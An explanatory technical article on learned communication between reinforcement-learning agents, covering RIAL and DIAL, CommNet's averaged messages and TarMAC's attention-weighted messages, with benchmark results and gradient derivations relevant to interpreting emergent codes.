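# CommNet, TarMAC and the interpretability of learned communication between reinforcement-learning agents

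## How agents learn to communicate through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. Many such systems have a communication channel that lets an agent send a message at each time step, which the others can take into account when they next act. Programmers can fix the content of these messages by hand, such as by having each robot in a football team broadcast its position and its distance from the ball. In learned communication, the agents develop the messages themselves during training. A message is then usually a vector, a list of real numbers, and nobody has decided what the numbers stand for.

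*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, which gives each agent the average of the other agents' vectors. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) replaced the plain average with an attention-weighted one, so a receiver can draw more on some senders than others. Such channels often improve teamwork, but people often cannot interpret the messages. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes learned continuous messages as opaque and hard to verify or reuse. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) reviewed 29 papers and thought interpretation was hardest in the better-performing systems, which rely on messages that nobody specified beforehand.

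### The problem the agents face

Researchers usually formalise the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its parts are:

- a set $S$ of states of the environment, and $N$ agents;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of possible observations $\Omega_i$;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the agents take those actions together;
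- an observation rule $O_i(\omega_i \mid s')$, the probability that agent $i$ sees $\omega_i$ in the new state;
- one reward $r = R(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which the whole team shares.

Each agent has a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed so far into a choice of action. Training aims to find the policies that together give the highest expected return $J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$, where $T$ is the length of an episode and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

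Decentralised control is harder than single-agent control because each agent must act well without knowing what its partners have seen. When a single agent sees the whole state, the problem is P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. When that agent has only a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and an exact one most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. If all the agents could share their observations instantly and without penalty, the problem would reduce to the single-agent one.

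A communication channel lets agents pool some of what they observe. In most of the tasks in this literature, it is useful because one agent can see things another cannot. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each has a partial view, since an agent that sees everything doesn't need a report on the state. This is slightly too strong, because a message can also announce an intention. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, give the example of a game in which a player can see all the payoffs and still gains from learning which move its partner is about to make.

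### Learning from reward

In practice each policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. One observation rarely suffices, so the network is usually recurrent: it carries forward a hidden state $h$, a vector that summarises what the agent has observed and received so far. Policy-gradient methods improve the network by moving $\theta$ a small step at a time in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\; Q(h,a)\right].$$

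Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$, and $Q(h,a)$ is the expected return after taking it. The first factor is the change in parameters that would make the chosen action more probable, and the second scales that change by the expected return. The simplest version, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and uses the return that followed the action as its estimate of $Q$. These estimates are noisy, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues subtract a baseline, the return that the network predicted from that state. An action then gains probability only when it did better than predicted. Das and colleagues train a second network, a critic, to estimate $Q$.

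Researchers commonly use parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one network. The agents still behave differently because they receive different observations and so build up different hidden states. Sharing reduces the number of parameters and speeds up learning. It also means that the sender and receiver are copies of the same network, so training never requires two different networks to develop a shared code.

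Researchers also use centralised training with decentralised execution, which Wittner calls the most commonly applied approach. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use information that no single agent has. For example, TarMAC's critic takes the hidden states and actions of all the agents as input. After training, the critic is discarded, and each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives.

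### Two ways to train a channel

Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways a sender could learn what to send, and researchers still organise the subject around the contrast between them.

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats the message as one more action, chosen from a finite set of symbols. At each step, the agent's network estimates a $Q$-value for every possible move in the environment and, separately, for every possible symbol. The agent normally picks the move and the symbol with the highest estimates, but occasionally chooses at random to explore. Training then corrects the estimates using the team's reward. This is Q-learning, which is related to policy-gradient methods but learns values first and derives the policy from them. Agents exchange nothing except the symbols, and each learner treats its partners as part of the environment.

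A useful message earns reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and the receiver has no reason to attend to a symbol that does not yet carry information. Random exploration therefore has to find both the sender's and the receiver's parts of the convention at the same time. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this problem with a two-agent example. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s^1$ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees another random bit $s^2$ and takes a binary action $a^2$. The reward is $(-1)^{s^1+s^2+a^2}$, so agent 2 can do better than chance only if it knows $s^1$. Before a code exists, agent 2's action is right half the time whatever agent 1 sends. Both messages therefore have an average value of zero, and because the sender's estimates are already zero, the expected correction to them is also zero.

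Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gets round this by connecting the networks. During training the message is a real number (or several), and it runs straight from the sender's output into the receiver's input. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter of a network contributed to an error, can then continue from the receiver back into the sender. In the example above, the update to the sender's parameters is

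$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,(Q - r)\;\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m}\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}\,\right],$$

where $Q$ is the receiver's prediction of the reward and $m$ is the message. The first factor is the receiver's error. The second is how much its prediction would move if the message moved, and the third is how the sender's parameters affect the message. Because the middle factor depends on what the receiver saw and did, wins and losses no longer cancel. The part of the sum that comes from the reward also has opposite signs for $s^1 = 0$ and $s^1 = 1$, so training pushes the two messages apart, and that separation is the beginning of a code.

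DIAL's tasks still required one-bit messages at execution, so the method rounds each message then, sending 1 if the raw number is positive and 0 otherwise. In training, it instead adds random noise to the raw number and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise was essential because it led the values to settle into two separate groups. Without it, they bunched in the middle of the range, where rounding destroys information.

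Foerster and colleagues compared the methods on a prison riddle. Each day a warden sends one randomly chosen prisoner into a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner in the room may declare that everyone has now been there, and the team scores 1 if that is true and −1 if it is false. Even with only four prisoners, a single agent has $4^{88572}$ possible policies. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with shared parameters found it soonest. With four, RIAL without parameter sharing did no better than agents with no communication channel. In a harder task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. DIAL solved this task, but RIAL failed to learn it.

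These experiments also produced some of the field's clearest interpretations. The researchers extracted a decision tree from 1,000 episodes of the three-prisoner game, which showed that after the second day, the switch position recorded whether one or two prisoners had visited. In the digit task, they could list the bit sent at each step for each digit, and the bits formed a binary code. Such a full account was possible because the messages were single bits and there were few facts worth sending, whereas a CommNet agent in the traffic task described below broadcasts 50 real numbers.

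Like DIAL, CommNet and TarMAC train communication by backpropagating through the messages, but they don't round the messages to discrete values. Their agents still sample actions in the environment, so the policy gradient turns reward into a learning signal at the receiver's choice of action, and backpropagation carries that signal through the combined message to every sender. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out that a continuous message works like one more layer of activations inside a single large network. In their view, only a discrete channel keeps a simulation genuinely multi-agent. Interpreting a continuous message may therefore be more like reading a hidden layer than translating a language.

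Some researchers still use discrete messages, partly because natural language is also discrete. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) find that nearly all the studies they review train the symbols with REINFORCE or with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax trick, which lets an approximate gradient pass through the choice of a symbol.

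Researchers call codes of either kind "emergent" because their meaning develops during training. At the start, the messages mean nothing and no rule governs their use; any later regularities come from the demands of the task. Bailey and colleagues stress that such a language has never existed before and need not contain anything like words. An emergent code therefore has no dictionary, and calling it a "language" does not show that it has the structure of one.

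### Traffic junction and predator-prey

Much of the evidence on CommNet, TarMAC and their successors comes from two small simulated worlds.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues built the traffic junction task. Cars enter a grid at random, each with a fixed route, and at every time step a car chooses either *gas*, which moves it one cell along its route, or *brake*, which keeps it in place. A car sees only the 3×3 block of cells around it but can send messages to all the others. When two cars occupy the same cell, they collide and the team loses 10 points, but the collision has no other effect on the simulation. The team also loses $0.01\tau$ points per car at every step, whether the car moves or waits, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the car arrived. This penalty discourages all the cars from simply stopping. A car that stayed on the grid for a full 40-step episode would lose the team about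 8 points, slightly less than one collision. An episode counts as a failure if it contains any collision.

| Version | Grid | Layout | Entry points | Most cars at once | Final arrival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7×7 | one junction, one-way roads | 2 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Standard | 14×14 | one junction, two-way roads | 4 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 18×18 | four junctions, two-way roads | 8 | 20 | 0.05 |

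The arrival probability applies to each entry point at each step, and training starts with lighter traffic and builds up to it.

In this environment, the benefit of communication depends on how much the cars can see. Das and colleagues found that cars with the 3×3 view and no communication succeeded in 84.9% of easy episodes and 74.1% of hard ones. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, removed the view, so that a car knew only its own location, route and last action. Cars without communication then succeeded in about 30% of easy episodes, and CommNet cars in 93%. Without communication, cars succeeded in only 3.4% of episodes on the standard grid, compared with 35 to 47% on the hard one. Singh and colleagues attributed this difference to denser traffic on the standard grid. Success rates from different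 papers are therefore hard to compare when the cars' fields of view differ, even if the grid is the same.

Singh and colleagues also introduced the usual version of predator-prey. Several predators start at random cells of a grid and search for one stationary prey. At each step a predator moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. It sees either the 3×3 block around it or, in the zero-vision setting, only its own cell, in which case it can find the prey only by landing on it. A predator receives a reward of −0.05 for each step of searching. Once it reaches the prey, it stays there and collects a positive reward until all the predators have arrived or time runs out. The main experiments used 3 predators on a 5×5 grid, 5 on 10×10 and 10 on 20×20, with limits of 20, 40 and 80 steps.

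A predator's gain from communicating depends on how it is rewarded for reaching the prey. When $n$ predators are on the prey, each receives $0.05n$ per step in the cooperative setting, $0.05$ in the mixed setting and $0.05/n$ in the competitive one. A predator that has found the prey therefore gains by calling the others in the cooperative setting, neither gains nor loses in the mixed setting, and loses in the competitive one. The mixed and competitive settings are not Dec-POMDPs, because the agents do not share a single reward. Communication can still help without a shared reward. In the mixed setting on the 10×10 grid, predators needed about 28 steps to finish without communication and about 13 with CommNet.

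### Three questions for an interpreter

If one car in the traffic junction sends a vector and another car brakes, explaining what happened requires answering three separate questions.

Researchers can examine who communicates with whom, including whether one agent sent anything at a given step and how much its vector contributed to what another received. CommNet weights every sender equally, so that contribution is fixed by design. Other systems learn during training who sends or how much weight each message gets, and researchers can inspect the resulting numbers.

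Another question is what the message encodes. The vector might vary with the sender's position, its route, its next move, or some mixture that matches no human concept. Answering this requires comparing messages with known facts about the sender, but that comparison doesn't show whether the message affected the car that braked.

Even if a message carries information, the receiver may not use it. The second car may have braked because it always brakes at that cell. Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" for messages that depend on what the sender observes or does, and "positive listening" for messages that change the receiver's behaviour. They showed that trained agents can have the first without the second. A receiver may also depend heavily on a vector that nobody has managed to decode.

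Higher reward alone does not prove that agents are communicating. Lowe and colleagues treat it as a coarse sign that the agents make some use of the channel. Lazaridou and Baroni are more sceptical, because a channel also adds capacity to the network, which could help learning without any communication. Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the results for the blind cars, whose success on the easy grid rose from about 30% to 93%, because it cannot supply a car with the positions of the others. Even there, the success rate does not show which messages prevented the collisions or what they contained.

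## CommNet: messages combined by averaging

CommNet averages the agents' hidden states, so an agent does not produce a separate message. Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed the model for teams that share a single reward, so no agent gains by withholding information.

### From observation to action

Take a team of $J$ agents at one time step. Agent $j$ has its own view $s_j$ of the environment, and an encoder $r$, usually a single-layer neural network, turns that view into a first hidden state $h_j^0 = r(s_j)$. The agents then go through $K$ rounds of communication before any of them acts. In each round $i$, a network module $f^i$ combines the agent's hidden state with the vector $c_j^i$ it has received:

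$$h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^i,\, c_j^i).$$

The channel then gives each agent the mean of the others' new hidden states:

$$c_j^{i+1} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} h_k^{i+1}.$$

In most of the experiments, the received vector starts at zero, so an agent first processes only its own view. After the last round, a decoder $q$ converts $h_j^K$ into a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. All the agents use the same $r$, $f^i$ and $q$.

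The simplest module is one linear layer followed by a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_j^{i+1} = \sigma(H^i h_j^i + C^i c_j^i).$$

The matrix $H$ determines how an agent's own hidden state affects its next one, and $C$ determines how the received average does. If $C$ multiplies some component of the hidden state by zero, that component has no effect on any receiver, even though every agent transmits it. A CommNet hidden state can therefore contain a lot of information that is effectively not part of the message.

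### The team as one network

If we stack the hidden states of all the agents into one long vector $\mathbf{h}$, a round of communication becomes an ordinary network layer, $\mathbf{h}^{i+1} = \sigma(T^i \mathbf{h}^i)$. For three agents the weight matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} H & C/2 & C/2 \\ C/2 & H & C/2 \\ C/2 & C/2 & H \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $J$ agents, the off-diagonal blocks are $C/(J-1)$. If each hidden state has 50 numbers, $H$ and $C$ contain 2,500 weights each, regardless of the number of agents. An unrestricted layer connecting ten such agents would have 250,000 weights.

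The order of the agents does not matter because the blocks in $T$ repeat. Renumbering the agents rearranges the rows and columns of $T$ in the same way, which leaves the matrix unchanged, so each agent gets the same action probabilities as before. The number of agents can also change during a run. When a car enters the traffic junction, $T$ gains a row and a column made from the same $H$ and $C$. The divisor $J-1$ grows by one, which keeps the received vector on roughly the same scale.

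CommNet treats all agents alike, which is a problem when similar agents need to act differently. In *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) analyse CommNet as a graph neural network, a network that passes vectors along the edges of a graph, with the agents as its nodes. They prove that two agents with identical observations and equivalent positions in the graph always get identical outputs. If two such agents need to take opposite actions, CommNet can do no better than give both a 50% chance of each action, so they will differ only half the time. Adding a unique identity number or random noise to each agent's observation solves the problem. In the lever and traffic tasks described below, the agents' observations already included identity numbers. Morris and colleagues also found that such additions can slow learning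 and lead to worse policies on tasks that don't need them.

Backpropagation runs through the same average in reverse. Let $\delta_k$ be the correction that training computes for receiver $k$ in some round, that is, the gradient with respect to $Hh_k + Cc_k$. The correction that reaches sender $j$ through the channel is then

$$\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} C^{\top}\delta_k ,$$

so a sender learns from the average of the corrections at all its receivers. If a larger value of some component would have helped one receiver and a smaller value would have helped another, the two corrections partly cancel, because both agents receive the same message.

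Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe three changes to the basic design. With local connectivity, agent $j$ averages only over the set $N(j)$ of agents within range:

$$c_j^{i+1} = \frac{1}{|N(j)|}\sum_{k \in N(j)} h_k^{i+1}.$$

Information can still travel further over several rounds, because neighbours pass on hidden states that reflect what they received earlier. Skip connections give the module the original encoding $h_j^0$ as a third input in every round, so the agent keeps direct access to its own observation. The recurrent version replaces the round $i$ with the time step $t$ and uses the same module throughout. Its agents exchange hidden states and act once per time step, so a message can affect the receivers' actions only from the next step on.

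### What an average destroys

Suppose two other cars each send a car a message of two numbers, where the first means "about to brake" and the second "about to drive on". If one sends $(1,0)$ and the other sends $(0,1)$, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The average is the same if both send $(0.5, 0.5)$. The receiver therefore cannot distinguish one car about to brake and one about to drive on from two cars that are both undecided. No later layer can recover the difference, because the module gets the same input in both cases.

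Averaging also removes information about which agent sent which message. If the two cars swap messages, the receiver gets the same average, so it can identify which car is braking only if the messages themselves include an identity or a position.

Averaging also discards the number of messages. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that a mean preserves the proportions of the different inputs but not their number. One car sending $(1,0)$ produces the same average as nine cars sending $(1,0)$, whereas the sums would be $(1,0)$ and $(9,0)$. In one of their experiments, networks sorted online discussion threads into two classes, with each thread represented as a graph whose nodes all had the same input feature. Networks that used sums classified 92.4% of the graphs correctly, while those that used means scored 50.0%, which is chance. CommNet's divisor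 lets the team vary in size, but it also removes a direct signal of that size.

### Codes that survive averaging

These losses depend on the messages, which training can change. In the two-car example, the average $(0.5,0.5)$ is ambiguous only because some cars send $(0.5,0.5)$. If every car sends either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, that average must come from one of each. More generally, senders can use a one-hot code, in which each possible fact has its own position in the vector and a sender reports a fact by putting a 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere. The average then contains the share of senders reporting each fact, and a receiver with access to the team size can recover the counts.

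Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this: when the possible inputs are countable, there is an encoding under which two groups of senders produce the same mean only if they contain each input in the same proportion. They also point out that a mean is as informative as a sum when inputs rarely repeat. For instance, if each car sends a one-hot identity, every non-zero entry in the average equals $1/(J-1)$, which reveals the number of cars.

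A one-hot code needs as many positions as there are facts, but much shorter codes are possible in principle. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) encodes a set in the base-4 digits of a single real number. Suppose senders with label 1 send 0.1 in base 4, those with label 2 send 0.01, and those with label 3 send 0.001. The messages from two senders with label 1 and one with label 3 add up to 0.201, and each digit counts the senders with one label. This stops working when the inputs vary continuously. To represent every continuous function of $M$ numbers, one from each sender, the summed vector needs at least $M$ dimensions.

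A code may also keep two situations distinct but so close together that a trained network confuses them. Sums can keep all inputs distinct and still strongly distort the distances between them, as *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) points out.

Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, found that CommNet agents can learn a compact code of this kind. In their game, the environment picks two labels from a larger pool and privately gives each agent one of them. Each agent must then say how many of the others have the same label. The researchers inspected a team of three agents with eight possible labels and messages of four numbers, too few for a one-hot code. The agents used only two of the four numbers. The messages for the eight labels lay along a curve, with one number growing roughly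 exponentially from label to label and the other roughly logarithmically. Because the curve bends, the midpoints between pairs of messages mostly fall in different places, so a receiver can work out which two labels went into the average.

In one case, two different pairs of labels produced nearly the same average message. Two senders with label 0 gave an average of about $(2.03, 1.91)$, while one with label 6 and one with label 7 gave $(2.05, 1.86)$. This is another instance of the two-car problem, and it matters to an agent with label 6, because the correct answer is zero in the first case and one in the second. The code was still good enough for the team to achieve its goal consistently.

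Averaging is least harmful when only one agent has anything to report. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) tested this case with five agents. Only one agent knew which of 20 actions earned a reward. Over 20 steps, the other agents earned 18.98 points on average with CommNet. The most they could expect was about 19, because the messages arrived one step late.

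### The experiments of 2016

Sukhbaatar and colleagues first tested CommNet on a lever game. The environment draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each must pull one of five levers at the same time. The reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled, and each agent sees only its own identity number. Agents without communication had almost nothing to learn and pulled 0.59 of the levers on average, below the 0.67 expected from uniformly random choices. CommNet agents trained from reward reached 0.94.

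They reached 0.99 when the researchers instead supplied the correct answer for each agent, found by sorting the five agents by identity number and assigning the levers in that order. Averaged messages can carry enough information to find this order. If each component of a message were 1 when the sender's number fell below some threshold and 0 otherwise, the average would give the share of the other agents below each threshold, and a receiver could work out its own place in the order. The trained agents' hidden states suggest that the agents communicated their numbers.

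The traffic junction and a combat game were harder, because agents had to act over many steps and learned only from reward. In the combat game, two teams of five started at random positions on a 15×15 grid. An agent could move one cell, attack an enemy in the 3×3 block around it, or do nothing, and it had to wait one step after an attack. An agent died after three hits. The opponents were bots programmed to attack the nearest enemy in range, or otherwise approach the nearest visible one. The bots shared their vision, so an agent seen by one was visible to all. The learning team lost a point for a defeat or a draw, and another 0.1 for each health point the enemy had left.

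The researchers compared CommNet with three other controllers. In the first, agents acted independently and had no communication channel. The second was a fully connected network that joined all the agents with unrestricted weights, so their number and order had to stay fixed. In the third, agents sent discrete symbols, and a receiver could tell which symbols the others had sent but not how many agents had sent each. The researchers tested each controller with three kinds of module: a feedforward network, a simple recurrent network, and an LSTM, a recurrent network built to retain information for longer.

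| Controller | Traffic failures (%): feedforward | Recurrent | LSTM | Combat wins (%): feedforward | Recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20.6 | 19.5 | 9.4 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Fully connected | 12.5 | 34.8 | 4.8 | 17.7 | 2.9 | 19.6 |
| Discrete messages | 15.8 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 29.1 | 33.4 | 46.4 |
| CommNet | 2.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 49.5 |

The traffic figures are for the standard 14×14 grid, and all figures are means over five training runs. CommNet had the fewest failures with every module. It also had the lowest failure rate on the easy grid, at 0.3%, compared with 15.8% for independent cars and 1.1% for cars with discrete messages. On the hard grid, CommNet failed in 22.5% of episodes, compared with 26.9% for independent cars and 28.2% for cars with discrete messages, but the standard deviations were about 6 points, so the runs do not establish a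 clear advantage. Averaging messages only over nearby cars gave a failure rate of 21.1% on the hard grid.

In combat, CommNet again had the highest mean win rate, but with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points. With LSTM modules, its 5-point lead over independent agents was well within that spread. The evidence is better for the feedforward version when agents could see a 5×5 block. In that setting, the win rate rose from 60.5% to 73.0%, and the runs varied by about 2 points or less. The fully connected network did worse in combat than no communication, although its weights could in principle reproduce everything CommNet does, so CommNet's repeated blocks evidently made learning easier.

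The comparison with discrete messages does not isolate the benefit of continuous ones, because the discrete agents also combined their messages by a different rule and had to learn what to send from reward alone, without gradients from the receivers.

A last experiment used no reinforcement learning. It treated each sentence of a short story as an agent, and the agents together had to answer a question about the story. The mean error across 20 kinds of question was 7.1% with CommNet, 15.2% without communication, and 4.2% with a network designed for such reasoning. Because an average does not depend on order, the researchers had to give each sentence an extra word marking its place in the story.

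### Averaging in larger teams

Vanneste and colleagues found that averaging held up better than attention as the team grew, contrary to their expectation. They trained CommNet on the label-counting game, first with the usual average and then with attention instead. Each message had 16 numbers, and agents had one round of communication and one chance to answer. The scores below are the average reward per agent, where 1 means that every agent answered correctly.

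| Agents | Labels | No communication | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.380 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Adding labels hardly affected the mean's performance, even when there were more labels than numbers in the message. Adding agents hurt both methods badly, and the difficulty seems to lie in learning to send and read a code for the labels. The information lost in averaging cannot alone explain the drop in performance, because three labels fit easily into a one-hot code of 16 numbers, and a receiver could recover the exact count of each label from the average. But as the team grows, there are more possible answers, and each sender makes less difference to the average, from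 1/2 with three agents to 1/23 with 24.

The game also suits the mean unusually well, because a receiver needs a count over the whole team and gains little from concentrating on a few senders. The attention version also has more parameters to learn. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) reports mixed results in battles from the video game StarCraft. On the hardest map, agents using attention won more often than agents using the mean, however many rounds of messages they exchanged. On two other maps, attention had an advantage when there was only one round, but the mean did about as well when the number of rounds was at least half the number of agents.

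### CommNet as a baseline

Researchers still use CommNet as a baseline for new methods. In predator-prey with ten agents on a 20×20 grid, Vijay and colleagues measured success in 79% of episodes with CommNet, 81% with TarMAC and 14% without communication.

CommNet's scores vary widely between studies, even on the same map. On the easy traffic grid, the cars in the original study succeeded in 99.7% of episodes, and the blind cars of Singh and colleagues in 93%. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.5% for cars that could see the cells around them. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.2% for blind cars, with a standard deviation of 19 points over four runs, but 77.0% on a harder version of the grid. Unstable training is a likelier explanation for the low score than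 a limit of the architecture.

Zhang and colleagues added two terms to CommNet's training objective. One favours messages with low entropy, meaning less varied numbers within a message, and the other favours messages that differ between agents. With these terms, CommNet's success rate rose from 71.5% to 99.8%, although the agents still combined their messages by averaging. A low baseline score therefore does not show that averaging destroyed information the cars needed.

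Canesse and colleagues identify a weakness in CommNet that is unrelated to averaging. One vector serves both as the agent's message and as the basis for its own decision, so shortening it to save bandwidth also leaves the agent less room to represent its own situation. Their system, SLIM, keeps a large vector for the decision and derives a small message from it. SLIM succeeded in 99.3% of episodes on the easy grid and 97.2% on the harder one, and its performance dropped little when messages became very short. Because SLIM also combines messages by attention, its lead over CommNet can't be attributed solely to separating the message from the decision vector.

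Averaged messages can even make a team perform worse. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) tested small groups of self-driving cars in a simulator with more realistic vehicle movement and measured how often every car reached its destination. CommNet raised the rate from 10.3% to 26.3% when cars had to merge lanes and made almost no difference on a highway, but it lowered the rate from 65.3% to 41.0% at an intersection. A CommNet car receives the average at every step, whether or not it is useful, and can ignore it only by learning weights that suppress it. With IntNet, in which cars also send predictions of their own next actions and learn which cars to send them to, every car reached its destination in 89.7% of the intersection episodes.

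## TarMAC: messages combined by attention

TarMAC, short for Targeted Multi-Agent Communication, replaces CommNet's plain average with a weighted one whose weights can differ between receivers. Das and colleagues give the example of a rescue team with a firefighting robot and a bomb-disposal robot. A report of smoke in the kitchen is useful to the firefighting robot and almost meaningless to the bomb-disposal robot, but averaging would give it the same weight for both. TarMAC agents learn how to weight messages from the task reward alone, without being told who should listen to whom.

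### Signatures, queries and values

Each agent's policy is a gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network that learns how much of its old hidden state to keep at each step. At time $t$, agent $i$ updates its hidden state $h_i^t$ using its new observation $\omega_i^t$ and the combined message $c_i^t$ it has received. The network then uses the hidden state to produce a probability for each action and a message for the other agents. In the standard setup, the hidden state has 128 numbers.

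The message has two parts, a signature $k$ and a value $v$:

$$m_i^t = \left[\,k_i^t,\; v_i^t\,\right].$$

The value, usually 32 numbers, is the message's content. The signature, usually 16 numbers, determines how much of that content each receiver takes in. The agent broadcasts both to the whole team, which receives them at the next time step.

Receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state. The query has the same length $d_k$ as a signature, so the receiver can compare the two with a dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product is large when the vectors point in the same direction. A softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights:

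$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp\left(q_j \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}.$$

Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps that growth from pushing nearly all the weight onto one message. For each receiver, the weights add up to 1. The combined message is the weighted sum of the values:

$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i .$$

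In what Das and colleagues call targeted communication, the sender broadcasts a single signature without naming a recipient, and any receiver with a similar query gives it a high weight. A message can therefore be meant for "whoever seeks blue" or "cars on the west-to-east road", but not for "car 2" by identity. The sender doesn't need to know which agents are present, which is useful when cars keep entering and leaving a junction. Das and colleagues describe one episode in which an agent searching for blue gave a high weight to a teammate crossing a blue patch, and later reached that patch. They infer that the teammate's signature encoded the colour it saw and that the searcher's query encoded its goal, although they did not decode either vector.

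TarMAC addresses messages by property, so two receivers with identical hidden states produce identical queries and get the same combined message. Attention therefore doesn't solve CommNet's problem with identical agents that need to act differently.

### A worked example

Suppose $d_k = 2$ and a receiver has the query $(2,0)$. It combines its own message with those from agents A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value is a single number.

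| Sender | Signature | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.77 | 10 | 7.7 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Receiver itself | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The receiver gets about 7.2, whereas a plain average of the three values would be 0. If its query were $(0,2)$, the same three messages would give it −7.2. Two agents can therefore get opposite information from the same messages, which is impossible with averaging.

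The length of the query also affects the weights. A query of $(4,0)$ gives A a weight of 0.94 and brings the result to 9.4, while a query of $(0,0)$ gives every message a weight of 1/3. TarMAC can therefore behave like mean pooling or come close to selecting a single sender. No weight is exactly zero, so every agent receives at least a little of each message. This is a drawback when agents compete, so for such tasks Das and colleagues combined TarMAC with the learned gate of Singh and colleagues.

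The combined message is still an average, so it can lose information. If B also had the signature $(2,0)$, A and B would get equal weights, and their values of 10 and −10 would cancel. Likewise, an agent searching for blue might hear from two teammates at different blue patches and receive a position between the two patches.

The receiver can disregard the other messages by attending to its own. If A and B both had the signature $(0,2)$, neither would match the query, and the receiver would give 0.67 of the weight to its own message and 0.16 to each of theirs. Without its own message in the sum, it would have to give 0.5 to each. Das and colleagues found that this self-attention improved performance, especially when an agent had already reached its goal and only needed to stay there.

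### How training shapes the weights

Backpropagation through the messages adjusts the signatures and queries as well as the values. Let $\delta_j$ be the gradient that reaches the combined message of receiver $j$. The gradient for the value of sender $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_{ji}\,\delta_j .$$

In TarMAC, the gradients that train the content of a sender's messages come mainly from agents that already give the sender a high attention weight, whereas CommNet weights the gradients from all receivers equally. Gradients from receivers that need different information are therefore less likely to cancel in TarMAC.

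For a value of one number, the effect of the signature on the combined message is

$$\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial k_i} = \frac{\alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - c_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; q_j .$$

In the worked example, adding 0.1 to the first entry of A's signature would raise the combined message by about 0.3, while the same change to B's signature would lower it by about 0.1. If the receiver would have done better with a higher combined message, training moves A's signature towards the query and B's away from it. Both gradients contain the factor $\alpha_{ji}$, so a receiver that gives a sender almost no weight has almost no influence on what that sender learns.

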